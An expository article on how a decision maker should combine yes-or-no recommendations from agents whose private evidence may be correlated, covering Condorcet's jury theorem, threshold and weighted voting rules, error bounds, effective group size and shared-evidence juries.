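# Combining yes-or-no recommendations from agents with correlated private information

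## The problem: a hidden state, private evidence and yes-or-no advice

Information aggregation is the problem of combining what several people know into one decision. In its simplest form, a decision maker has to guess which of two states the world is in by consulting agents who have each seen private evidence and answer only yes or no. The problem arises in jury theory, forecast combination and the study of expert advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the first theorem of this kind goes back to Condorcet, who in 1785 studied majority voting between two options by competent, independent voters. Independence is a strong assumption, since people often draw on the same facts. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its decision maker knows how reliable each agent is, but not how the agents'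 recommendations are correlated.

### A survey during an epidemic

Arieli and colleagues use the example of a region that must decide, during a pandemic, whether to impose containment measures. The measures do more good than harm if illness is rising there, and more harm than good otherwise. The official in charge cannot observe whether illness is rising, but each resident sees how many people in her own circle have fallen ill. So the official anonymously surveys the residents on one question, whether to impose the measures, and receives a count of those who said yes.

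*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey much like this one, which a Carnegie Mellon group ran through Facebook in the United States, with about 50,000 responses a day. The group used it to estimate how many people knew someone sick in their local community. Across 956 counties, for much of the year from April 2020, this estimate matched the geography of confirmed cases better than insurance claims, antigen tests or the survey's own estimate of how many people were ill. Respondents gave observations rather than advice, so the finding supports the example's premise that ordinary residents hold useful private evidence, but it does not show how to combine their recommendations.

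### The model

The *state* is unknown. It is 1 if yes is the correct answer (illness is rising) and 0 if no is correct. The *prior*, written μ, is the probability of state 1 before anyone has seen evidence. Each agent then sees a *private signal*, evidence that the others do not see, and uses Bayes' rule to revise the prior into a *posterior belief*, her new probability of state 1. In the basic model the signal is either "no", which gives her the posterior p1, or "yes", which gives her the higher posterior p2.

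Her *recommendation* is yes or no, depending on which state she now thinks is more likely. The threshold is a belief of 1/2 because the model treats a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally harmful, which is doubtful for an epidemic. If ignoring a real outbreak did nine times as much damage as needless measures, a resident who shared the official's aims would recommend measures once her belief in an outbreak reached 0.1. Arieli and colleagues note that their two-state results extend easily to unequal payoffs like these, so the assumption of equal harm is mainly a convenience.

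The recommendations are useful only if p1 is below 1/2 and p2 is above it. Suppose that the prior is 0.9 and that a resident's evidence moves her probability of state 1 either down to 0.6 or up to 0.95. She recommends yes in both cases, so the official learns nothing from the survey, even though her evidence is informative. Seeing the evidence itself would have helped the official. If two residents both dropped to 0.6 on independent evidence, Bayes' rule would put the probability of state 1 at only 0.2, but both would still recommend yes.

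Two error rates describe a single agent completely, as far as her recommendations go. The *false-yes rate* a is the probability that she says yes in state 0, and the *true-yes rate* b is the probability that she says yes in state 1. Both follow from μ, p1 and p2. The step that makes this possible is a general fact about Bayesian beliefs, which *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) gives under the name of the martingale condition: an agent's posterior, averaged over the signals she might get, equals the prior. If q is the probability that she gets the "yes" signal, then q·p2 + (1 − q)·p1 = μ, and so q = (μ − p1)/(p2 − p1). The probability that she says yes *and* the state is 1 is q·p2. Dividing it by μ, the probability of state 1, gives b, and the same step for state 0 gives a:

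b = q · p2 / μ

a = q · (1 − p2) / (1 − μ)

Bayes' rule also gives the posteriors from the rates: p2 = μb / (μb + (1 − μ)a), and p1 = μ(1 − b) / (μ(1 − b) + (1 − μ)(1 − a)). Someone who knows the prior can therefore start with either the rates or the posteriors.

The running example has an even prior, μ = 1/2, and residents whose evidence moves them to 0.3 or 0.7. Then q = 0.2/0.4 = 1/2, and the formulas give a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. A resident says yes 70% of the time when illness is rising and 30% of the time when it is not, so she is right 70% of the time in either state. Real advisers may lack this symmetry. With μ = 1/2, a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, for example, an agent rarely misses state 1 but raises many false alarms. She is right 75% of the time overall, 90% in state 1 and 60% in state 0. Her yes raises the probability of state 1 only to about 0.69, while her no lowers it to about 0.14. Her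 no is therefore stronger evidence than her yes, but a simple count of votes gives them equal weight.

*Symmetric agents* all have the same a and b. Arieli and colleagues defend this assumption for the survey because the respondents are ordinary citizens whose reliability the official does not know. They also apply the model to one researcher who repeats the same experiment many times. In that case, a is the test's false-positive rate, 1 − b is its false-negative rate, and any dependence between results comes from how the researcher collects samples. Symmetry is less plausible for a panel of named specialists. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) drop the assumption in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* and let each source have its own known reliability.

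The model also assumes that agents report truthfully, each recommending what she would do based on her own signal alone. Arieli and colleagues consider this natural in surveys where respondents do not know how the decision maker will use their answers, and they assume that everyone wants a correct guess. Even so, an agent who knows the rule may see a reason to misreport. The model does not cover agents who answer in turn, where later agents hear the earlier answers and may stop relying on their own evidence.

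The official receives the *yes-share* ν, the fraction of agents who recommend yes. With ten respondents, it takes one of eleven values (0, 0.1, ..., 1). *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) also uses a single fraction to describe an anonymous population with two possible beliefs. Leaving out the names can lose information if the official knows, say, that the first two respondents share a house. If the official knows only that the agents are symmetric, the names do not help against the worst possible correlation. Any rule that treats agents differently can be averaged over all orderings of the names, and Arieli and colleagues show that the averaged rule, which depends only on the count, has a worst case no worse than the original's.

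An *aggregation rule* f turns the yes-share into an action: f(ν) is the probability of guessing state 1 when the yes-share is ν. Majority rule sets f(ν) = 1 whenever ν exceeds 1/2 and f(ν) = 0 whenever it falls short. The *random dictator rule*, which follows one agent drawn at random, sets f(ν) = ν. A guess earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a rule's value is simply its probability of being right:

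accuracy = μ · E[f(ν) in state 1] + (1 − μ) · E[1 − f(ν) in state 0]

E is the average over all the yes-shares that might occur in that state. With one agent whose recommendation is always followed, the expression reduces to μb + (1 − μ)(1 − a), which is 0.7 in the running example and is the benchmark that any use of many recommendations has to beat.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A resident's private evidence usually carries much more information than a two-valued signal. One resident may have watched half her street fall ill, while another has only heard a colleague cough. Suppose residents with striking evidence have a posterior of 0.9 or 0.1, each with probability 1/6, and residents with faint evidence have a posterior of 0.6 or 0.4, each with probability 1/3. Everyone at 0.6 or 0.9 says yes, and their average belief is (0.9 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 0.7. The average belief among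 those who say no is 0.3.

These are the p1 and p2 of the running example, and they match for a general reason. For any kind of signal, let p2 be the average posterior of an agent who says yes and p1 the average posterior of an agent who says no. When the official hears one yes and nothing else, the probability of state 1 is exactly p2, because the official cannot tell which signal led to the answer and has to average over the possibilities. The rates a and b follow from the same formulas as before. A decision maker who receives only recommendations is in the same position as if the agents had seen two-valued signals, even if the decision maker knows every detail of how the agents' evidence arises. Arieli and colleagues prove this equivalence for arbitrary signals, including continuous ones, as long as both answers have some chance of occurring.

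The reports, however, leave out how strong each belief is. Suppose that three residents with independent evidence hold the beliefs 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. With an even prior, independent evidence combines by multiplying the odds, so state 1 is 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4 times as likely as state 0. The official sees only one yes and two noes. If each report is right 70% of the time, the odds from the reports alone are (7/3) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 3/7, and the sensible guess is state 0. A rule that used the strength of each belief would do better, and the best such rule is well established for independent voters. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* gives it as a vote that weights each answer by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right on that particular question. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* points out that majority voting ignores individual confidence.

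A yes-or-no recommendation leaves out the adviser's reasons and sources as well as the strength of their belief. If two residents both say yes because the same neighbour is in hospital, the official sees two votes but has only one piece of evidence. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of doctors who base their recommendations on the same study. A decision maker who knew the reasons could spot the overlap, but a tally of votes doesn't show it.

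### What the decision maker knows and does not know

The *information structure* is the joint probability distribution of the state and all the agents' signals. In the two-valued model, it assigns a probability to every combination of a state and a list of n answers. With ten agents, there are 2,048 combinations. The decision maker knows the prior and each agent's a and b, which place only a few constraints on these probabilities. They leave open the *correlation*, which is the dependence between agents' recommendations given the state.

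The qualification about the state matters because agents who do better than chance tend to agree even if they have never met. In the running example, two residents with separate evidence give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for two people flipping coins. The residents' signals are *conditionally independent*, which means that within either state, one resident's signal provides no information about the other's. Correlation here means more agreement or disagreement than conditional independence would produce.

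For two residents, the unknown part is one number in each state, the probability that both say yes. The following table shows three possibilities for state 1. In every row, each resident says yes 70% of the time.

| How the evidence relates, in state 1 | Both say yes | They split | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always see the same thing | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditionally independent | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
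| As opposed as possible | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The official could not distinguish these rows by studying one resident's track record, however long. The main reason for treating a and b as known and the correlation as unknown is that the official can learn the rates from individual histories but the correlation only from joint ones. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that the sample needed to estimate a joint distribution grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that people often fail to account for correlation even when they have the information. With an anonymous survey, the official needs less data than this, because they have to estimate only the distribution of the yes-share in each state, not the probability of every list of answers. But each past epidemic provides only one observation of the yes-share, and a region may have had very few epidemics.

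Suppose ten residents reply and all say yes. If their recommendations were conditionally independent, the odds in favour of state 1 would be (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If all ten had seen the same evidence, the probability of state 1 would be 0.7, no higher than after asking one of them. The prior, a, b and the survey result are the same in both cases. When do many recommendations give more information than one, and how should a decision maker who may not know the correlation combine them?

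## Combining independent recommendations

When signals are conditionally independent, the arithmetic that gave odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 for ten unanimous residents also handles a divided vote. Suppose that k of the n residents say yes. In state 1, each resident says yes with probability b whatever the others say, so any particular list of answers with k yeses has probability bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In state 0, a takes the place of b. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

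odds of state 1 = μ/(1 − μ) × (b/a)ᵏ × ((1 − b)/(1 − a))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each yes multiplies the odds by b/a, which is above 1, and each no multiplies them by (1 − b)/(1 − a), which is below 1. The order of the answers does not matter, so the official loses nothing by hearing only the count. Taking natural logarithms turns the products into sums:

log odds = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + k ln(b/a) + (n − k) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

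The official's best rule is to guess 1 when this sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. No other rule is right more often, because for each possible count this one guesses the state that is more likely to occur together with that count. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, derive the same rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the standard result on choosing between two hypotheses, and allow every agent to have different error rates.

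Changing one no to a yes always raises the log odds by the same amount, so the rule comes down to a threshold on the yes-share. The official should guess 1 when ν exceeds

ν* = [ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + (1/n) ln((1 − μ)/μ)] / [ln(b/a) + ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))]

Simple majority is the special case ν* = 1/2. It arises when the prior is even, which removes the term with μ, and a = 1 − b, which makes a yes and a no equally strong evidence. The running example meets both conditions. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors of any rule under these conditions. Small departures from them may not change the rule, because votes come in whole numbers. With three agents, any threshold between 1/3 and 2/3 amounts to majority rule.

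An uneven prior changes the number of votes needed. Suppose that agents are right 70% of the time in either state but the prior is only 0.1, so that the odds start at 9 to 1 against state 1. Each yes vote in excess of the no votes multiplies the odds of state 1 by 7/3. A lead of two votes multiplies them by 5.4, which is too little, and a lead of three by 12.7, which is enough. The official therefore needs yes to lead by at least three votes whatever the number of agents, which means 7 votes out of 11, or 64%, but only 52 out of 101. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, work out the best special majority from the bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group. On these assumptions, a strong prior alone cannot justify requiring the same two-thirds majority in a committee of 11 and an assembly of 101.

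### When a no counts for more than a yes

A yes from an agent with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 2.25, while a no divides them by 6, so one no outweighs two yeses. With an even prior, the threshold share of yeses is ln 6/(ln 2.25 + ln 6), or about 0.69.

Three agents must therefore all say yes before the official guesses 1. If two say yes and one says no, the odds of state 1 are 2.25²/6 = 0.84, so state 0 is slightly more likely. With ten agents, the official needs at least seven yeses. If six say yes and four say no, state 0 is ten times as likely as state 1, even though most agents said yes. The table compares the accuracy of this rule with majority rule, with majority ties broken by a coin toss.

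| Agents (a = 0.4, b = 0.9) | Yeses needed | Best rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.916 | 0.837 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.966 | 0.866 |

With ten agents, majority rule makes four times as many errors as the best rule. The extra errors come from how the official counts the answers, since the agents are good sources. Ten agents who were right 75% of the time in both states would have the same individual accuracy, and majority rule would be the best way to combine their answers, but its accuracy would be only 0.951. The agents with lopsided errors are more useful than agents like that to an official who knows a and b, and much less useful to one who uses majority rule.

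### Condorcet's jury theorem

Majority rule needs no knowledge of a, b or μ, so it is attractive even where it is not the best rule. Condorcet's theorem, from an essay of 1785, gives conditions under which it works well. According to Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, Condorcet wanted to give members of a society sufficient assurance that juries and electorates decide correctly. A correct jury convicted the guilty and freed the innocent, and a correct electorate chose the candidate or law that best served the common good. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report that scholars forgot this part of Condorcet's work until Black rediscovered it in 1958.

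By the theorem, if the agents' signals are conditionally independent and a < 1/2 < b, the accuracy of majority rule rises with each increase in the (odd) number of agents and tends to 1 as that number grows without limit.

The proof works within one state at a time, so the prior plays no part in it. Let p be the probability that an agent is right in the state in question, which is b in state 1 and 1 − a in state 0. The assumptions make p greater than 1/2 in both. Start with n = 2m + 1 agents and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the original vote was decided by a margin of one, and then only if they both vote against the original majority. This can happen in two ways:

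- The original majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right. The probability is C(n, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹ × p², where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose which m agents are right.
- The original majority was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The probability is C(n, m) pᵐ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ × (1 − p)².

Subtracting the losses from the gains gives the change in accuracy:

gain from two more agents = C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

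This is positive whenever p exceeds 1/2, which proves that accuracy rises. The limit follows from the fraction of agents who are right, which has average p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its average. It implies that the probability of this fraction being 1/2 or lower is at most p(1 − p)/(n(p − 1/2)²), which goes to 0 as n grows.

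In the running example, p is 0.7 in both states, and the gain formula gives the accuracy of majority rule step by step. Going from one agent to three raises accuracy by 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, and going from three to five raises it by another 0.053.

| Agents (each right 70% of the time) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of majority rule | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

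These figures are averages over all possible votes. Once the official has seen the vote, the probability that the majority is right depends on its lead. With an even prior and a = 1 − b, each no cancels one yes, so the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of the lead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. If only two advisers are consulted and they agree, the probability that they are right is also 84.5%, because their lead is also two.

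*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) mentions unpublished work by Nicholas Miller, who created an imaginary exam candidate by taking the most common answer that real candidates gave to each question. This candidate scored well above the real candidates' mean. The result fits the theorem but is only weak evidence for it, because beating the mean is much easier than approaching certainty.

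### Why both error rates matter

Condorcet's own version of the theorem gives each voter a single probability of being right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, without conditioning on the state. For agents with a = 1 − b, this follows from conditional independence, because they are equally reliable in both states. For other agents the assumption fails. If they do much better in state 1 than in state 0, learning that one of them was right makes state 1 more likely, and so makes it more likely that the others were right too. The encyclopedia's state-conditional version handles this by requiring agents to be right more often than not in each state separately, which means a < 1/2 < b.

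Majority rule can become less accurate as agents are added, even if each agent is right more than half the time on average. Take a = 0.55, b = 0.9 and an even prior. A single agent is right 90% of the time in state 1 and 45% in state 0, or 67.5% overall. Majority rule is right about 70% of the time with three or five agents, 68% with 11 and about 58% with 101, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the number grows further. This is because slightly more than half of a large population says yes in state 0, so the majority is almost always wrong in that state and almost always right in state 1.

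In this example, the yes-share settles near 0.9 in state 1 and near 0.55 in state 0, so any threshold between those values will separate the states in a large enough population. The best threshold is about 0.75, and with it 11 agents are right 92% of the time. In general, the best threshold for a large population always lies between a and b, so an official who knows both rates approaches certainty as the population grows, provided b is greater than a. Majority rule does the same only if 1/2 also lies between a and b.

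Agents like these need not be careless. Suppose that the prior is 0.7 and that a resident's evidence moves her belief to either 0.3 or 0.8. The formulas of the basic model give b = 0.91 and a = 0.53, and one resident alone is right 78% of the time. A very large majority would say yes in both states, so it would be right only 70% of the time, no more than an official who consulted nobody and always guessed 1. Each resident has already used the prior in forming her recommendation, and counting heads in effect counts the prior once per resident. The threshold rule corrects for this by asking for a yes-share of about 0.76. (A resident who expected the official to use majority rule might also do better to vote against her own signal now and then.)

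### How fast the error falls

Chebyshev's inequality shows that the error goes to zero as the number of agents n grows, but its bound is much larger than the actual error. For agents who are right 70% of the time, the bound is 5.25/n, or about 5% with 101 agents. Kontorovich and Avital's bounds are much tighter, and they apply to the best rule for any prior and any error rates.

Their argument for the upper bound has a short chain of steps. For any list of answers, the best rule errs with a probability equal to the smaller of two numbers, the probability of that list together with state 1 and its probability together with state 0. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Conditional independence lets this square root split into one factor per agent, and adding up over all lists gives the factor √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) for each. That factor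 is at most √(1 − (b − a)²), so

error of the best rule ≤ √(μ(1 − μ)) × (1 − (b − a)²)^(n/2)

The error therefore falls at least exponentially in the number of agents, and the rate depends on the gap between the true-yes rate and the false-yes rate. For symmetric errors, where a = 1 − b, Kontorovich and Avital also prove a lower bound, which shows that the upper one is not far off. In the running example the numbers are these:

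| Agents | Chebyshev's limit | Upper bound | Actual error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| 31 | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.0095 | 0.0032 |
| 101 | 0.052 | 0.000075 | 0.000013 | 0.000001 |

The gap b − a is 0.4 here, and the upper bound shrinks tenfold with about every 26 additional agents. If the agents were right only 60% of the time, the gap would be 0.2 and a tenfold reduction would take about 113 additional agents, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Grofman and colleagues list a similar trade-off between the number of agents and their ability as the Dummkopf–Witkopf theorem. By its formula, about 50 agents who are right 60% of the time are equivalent to 11 who are right 70% of the time.

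An official with 101 independent informants, each right 70% of the time, would be wrong about 13 times in a million, which is hard to believe of any real survey. The encyclopedia concludes that theorems that predict near-infallible crowds may be best read as arguments against their own premises. Since 70% accuracy is a modest assumption, the premise to doubt is independence, which fails when votes are correlated.

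### Agents of unequal ability

If agents differ in ability and the decision maker knows by how much, their votes should carry different weights. For agents who are right with probability pᵢ in both states, and an even prior, the best rule gives each a weight of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) and follows the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman reached this result independently, and Shapley and Grofman note that it already existed in pattern recognition and automata theory. Their example has five people who are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best two gives an accuracy of 0.900, and equal votes give only 0.877. The best rule gives each strong member a weight of 2.20 and each weak one 0.41, so the two strong members decide when they agree and the other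 three break the tie when they do not, which gives an accuracy of 0.927. An agent's weight depends only on her own ability, but her influence also depends on the abilities of the others. In a group with accuracies 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the best member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the weakest member's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority of the three.

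The weights require exact accuracies, but a decision maker may know only how the experts rank. In *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues look for rules that perform well for every set of accuracies consistent with a ranking, and the best rule depends on the criterion. One criterion is to minimise the worst-case ratio of the rejected answer's likelihood, given the votes, to the chosen answer's. The resulting rule adopts the answer of the top-ranked experts whenever slightly more than a third of all experts, starting from the best, agree. Another criterion is to maximise the worst-case likelihood of the chosen answer. This gives majority rule, with ties broken against the least accurate expert.

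Independence also makes it possible to estimate agents' ability without learning the correct answers. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem on marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key, which uses the share of questions on which a candidate agrees with the majority in place of the candidate's true score. If two independent agents are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An official who sees two residents agree 58% of the time over many questions can solve for p and get 0.7, provided that the residents are right more often than wrong. This estimate depends on independence. Two residents who always saw the same evidence would agree every time, and the equation would give p = 1 even if they were often wrong.

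## What correlation does to the value of many opinions

Even residents with separate evidence tend to agree, because they all respond to the same state. In the running example, this alone gives two residents' answers a correlation coefficient of 0.16 over many epidemics, on a scale from −1 to 1 where unrelated answers have a coefficient of 0. Two independent residents who were each right 90% of the time would have a coefficient of 0.64.

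Covariance, the quantity behind the coefficient, is the probability that both agents say yes minus the product of their separate probabilities of saying yes. It splits into two parts:

covariance of two answers = average covariance within a state + μ(1 − μ)(b − a)²

The term with (b − a)² comes from the state. It is zero only if a = b, and then the recommendations carry no information at all. The average covariance within a state is the part that limits learning. To put it on the same scale as the coefficient, let p be the probability that an agent says yes in the state in question (b in state 1, a in state 0), and define

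ρ = (probability that both say yes in that state − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The value of ρ may differ between the two states, but most of the examples below use the same value in both.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, draws the same distinction by measuring the covariance of voters' errors, not of their votes. Two infallible voters always agree, but their errors have zero covariance. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, test for correlation with a thought experiment. Suppose an observer knows a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. If the votes are conditionally independent, the ten votes give her no reason to expect the eleventh juror to acquit. If she does expect it, perhaps because she thinks the evidence must be misleading, she thinks the votes are correlated.

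Correlation also distorts estimates of agents' ability based on how often they agree. With ρ = 0.2, two residents who are each right 70% of the time agree 66.4% of the time. An official who assumed independence would infer that each is right 79% of the time.

### The effective number of agents

Within a state, each of the n answers has variance p(1 − p), counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the yes-share:

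Var(ν) = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

With ρ = 0 this is the familiar p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks to zero as the group grows. With a positive ρ it shrinks only to ρp(1 − p), however many agents reply. Setting the expression equal to p(1 − p)/m and solving for m gives the number of independent agents whose yes-share would have the same variance:

effective number of agents = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit (1/ρ) |
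|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If 100 agents' opinions have a correlation of 0.2, their average has about the same variance as the average of five independent opinions, and adding another 900 agents would barely reduce it. Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective size of a group of 100, but it raises the rate at which two agents agree only from 58% to 58.4%. Detecting that difference in any one pair would take an enormous number of past cases.

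Negative correlation reduces the variance, but in a large group the average correlation can only be slightly negative. Since a variance cannot be negative, the average ρ cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 agents. Even so, a small negative correlation can be very valuable. If exactly seven of ten residents were right on each case, and each resident was right 70% of the time, ρ would be −1/9 and the majority would always be right.

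### Equal variance, unequal accuracy

The effective number does not measure accuracy, because the variance describes how widely the yes-share is spread, not how often it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A group of 100 agents with ρ = 0.2 has an effective number of about five, but its accuracy can differ from that of five independent agents. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, takes three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two, and searches for the joint distributions under which majority rule does worst and best.

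| Pattern | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst, ρ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best, ρ = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

The worst and best patterns have the same average, variance and effective number (2.1), but the jury is less accurate than one of its members in the worst pattern and more accurate than an independent jury in the best. Every wrong verdict in the worst pattern comes from exactly two mistaken jurors, the fewest that can produce a wrong verdict. In the best pattern, the verdict is wrong only when all three jurors are mistaken, so the same number of individual mistakes produces fewer wrong verdicts.

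Someone who knows only p and ρ therefore has to assume something more to get a single figure, and Kaniovski proves two theorems with different results. The first assumes that there is no dependence beyond that between pairs. Positive correlation then always lowers the accuracy of majority rule. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, his formula gives an accuracy of 0.734 for three agents, 0.718 for seven and 0.695 for eleven, the last of which is worse than asking one agent. (Eleven is the largest odd group for which this assumption allows a correlation as high as 0.2.) The second theorem uses the distribution closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences. Correlation then has no effect on the accuracy of majority rule, which is 0.784 for three agents, exactly as if they were independent. Correlation makes lopsided votes more common and narrow ones rarer, and the effects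 on correct verdicts cancel.

Under some patterns of correlation, extra yes votes can even be evidence for state 0. Suppose that in state 1 exactly seven of ten residents always say yes, while in state 0 all ten say yes 30% of the time and all ten say no otherwise. Every resident still has a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, but a unanimous yes proves that the state is 0. Majority rule is right 85% of the time, while an official who knew the pattern and guessed 1 only after exactly seven yeses would always be right. According to Pivato, Shapley and Grofman showed in 1984 that under some correlations the best rule is not monotonic, meaning that an extra yes can move the decision towards no.

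### When everyone reads the same evidence

The jurors in a trial all hear the same testimony, and in most legal systems they must ignore anything they learned elsewhere. Dietrich and List ask what happens if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and the jurors can think of no explanation except that the person was there. Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury will get even this case right, which is hard to believe.

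In their model, the state influences the body of evidence, which in turn influences each vote. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another and of the state. A juror now counts as competent if she is more likely than not to reach the conclusion that an ideal observer would draw from the same evidence. Her probability of doing so may be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing. Evidence is *misleading* when even the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

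For any given evidence, the jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to read it correctly, so Condorcet's theorem still implies that the majority of a large jury almost certainly reaches the ideal reading. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right therefore tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads 10% of the time in either state, that limit is 90%. With an even prior, no other voting rule can do better, since the votes contain no information about the state that the evidence does not, and the ideal observer already makes the best use of the evidence.

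The following table assumes that each juror reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. One juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The lower row gives the accuracy of independent jurors with the same individual ability.

| Jurors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, misleading 10% of the time | 0.740 | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Separate evidence | 0.740 | 0.832 | 0.886 | 0.959 | above 0.999 |

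With three jurors the two rows differ only slightly, so a small panel barely shows the ceiling. The gap widens once there are enough votes to average out most of the noise in how jurors read the evidence, because more votes cannot remove the noise in the evidence itself.

The same ceiling limits how confident anyone can be in a verdict. With an even prior, the probability of guilt is 0.89 if three of these jurors all vote guilty and 0.90 if ten million do. Dietrich and List conclude that when the law requires a probability of, say, 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt, no jury vote can meet the standard in such a case. In a very large jury, a guilty vote of about 80%, which is what jurors of this ability should produce when the evidence points to guilt, leads to the same probability of guilt as a unanimous vote.

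How far this argument applies outside courtrooms depends on how much of the evidence is shared. Dietrich and List contrast the ordinary jury with one in which each new member brings new, independent evidence. Condorcet's conclusion may hold for the second kind of jury. Residents who report on their own circles are closer to that case, but they move towards the shared-evidence case if they start basing their view of the epidemic on the same news bulletin.

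### Exchangeable votes and de Finetti's theorem

The jury with shared evidence is a special case of a group whose votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a list of votes does not depend on the order of the names. This holds, for example, when nobody can tell the agents apart. If the group could grow without limit and stay exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that the votes behave as if a number α were first drawn at random and each agent then voted independently, with probability α of being right. α may vary from case to case because some cases are easier than others or because the shared evidence is sometimes bad.

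This makes majority rule simple to analyse within either state. For a given α, the fraction of agents who are right tends to α as the group grows. The majority of a very large group is therefore right if α is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below, and the accuracy of majority rule tends to the probability that α exceeds 1/2 (ignoring ties). An agent's own accuracy is the average of α, and the correlation between two agents is

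ρ = Var(α) / (p(1 − p))

where p is now the probability that one agent is right. Since a variance is never negative, exchangeable groups of unlimited size cannot have negative correlation.

The next table describes four groups. In each, agents are right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.2, so the effective number cannot exceed five.

| Why the agents are correlated | Majority's limit |
|---|---|
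| One time in five they all see the same signal; otherwise their evidence is separate | 94% |
| They share evidence that misleads them 15% of the time, and each reads it correctly 79% of the time | 85% |
| 46% of cases are easy (each is right 92% of the time) and the rest hard (51%) | 100% |
| 51% of cases are easy (each is right 90% of the time) and the rest hard (49%) | 51% |

Five independent agents would be right 83.7% of the time, which is close to the figure for shared evidence and far from the other three. The last two groups are nearly identical, but as the number of agents grows, an individual accuracy of 51% on hard cases eventually makes the majority infallible, whereas 49% makes it wrong on all of them. With a hundred agents, either majority would still do only slightly better or worse than a coin toss on the hard cases.

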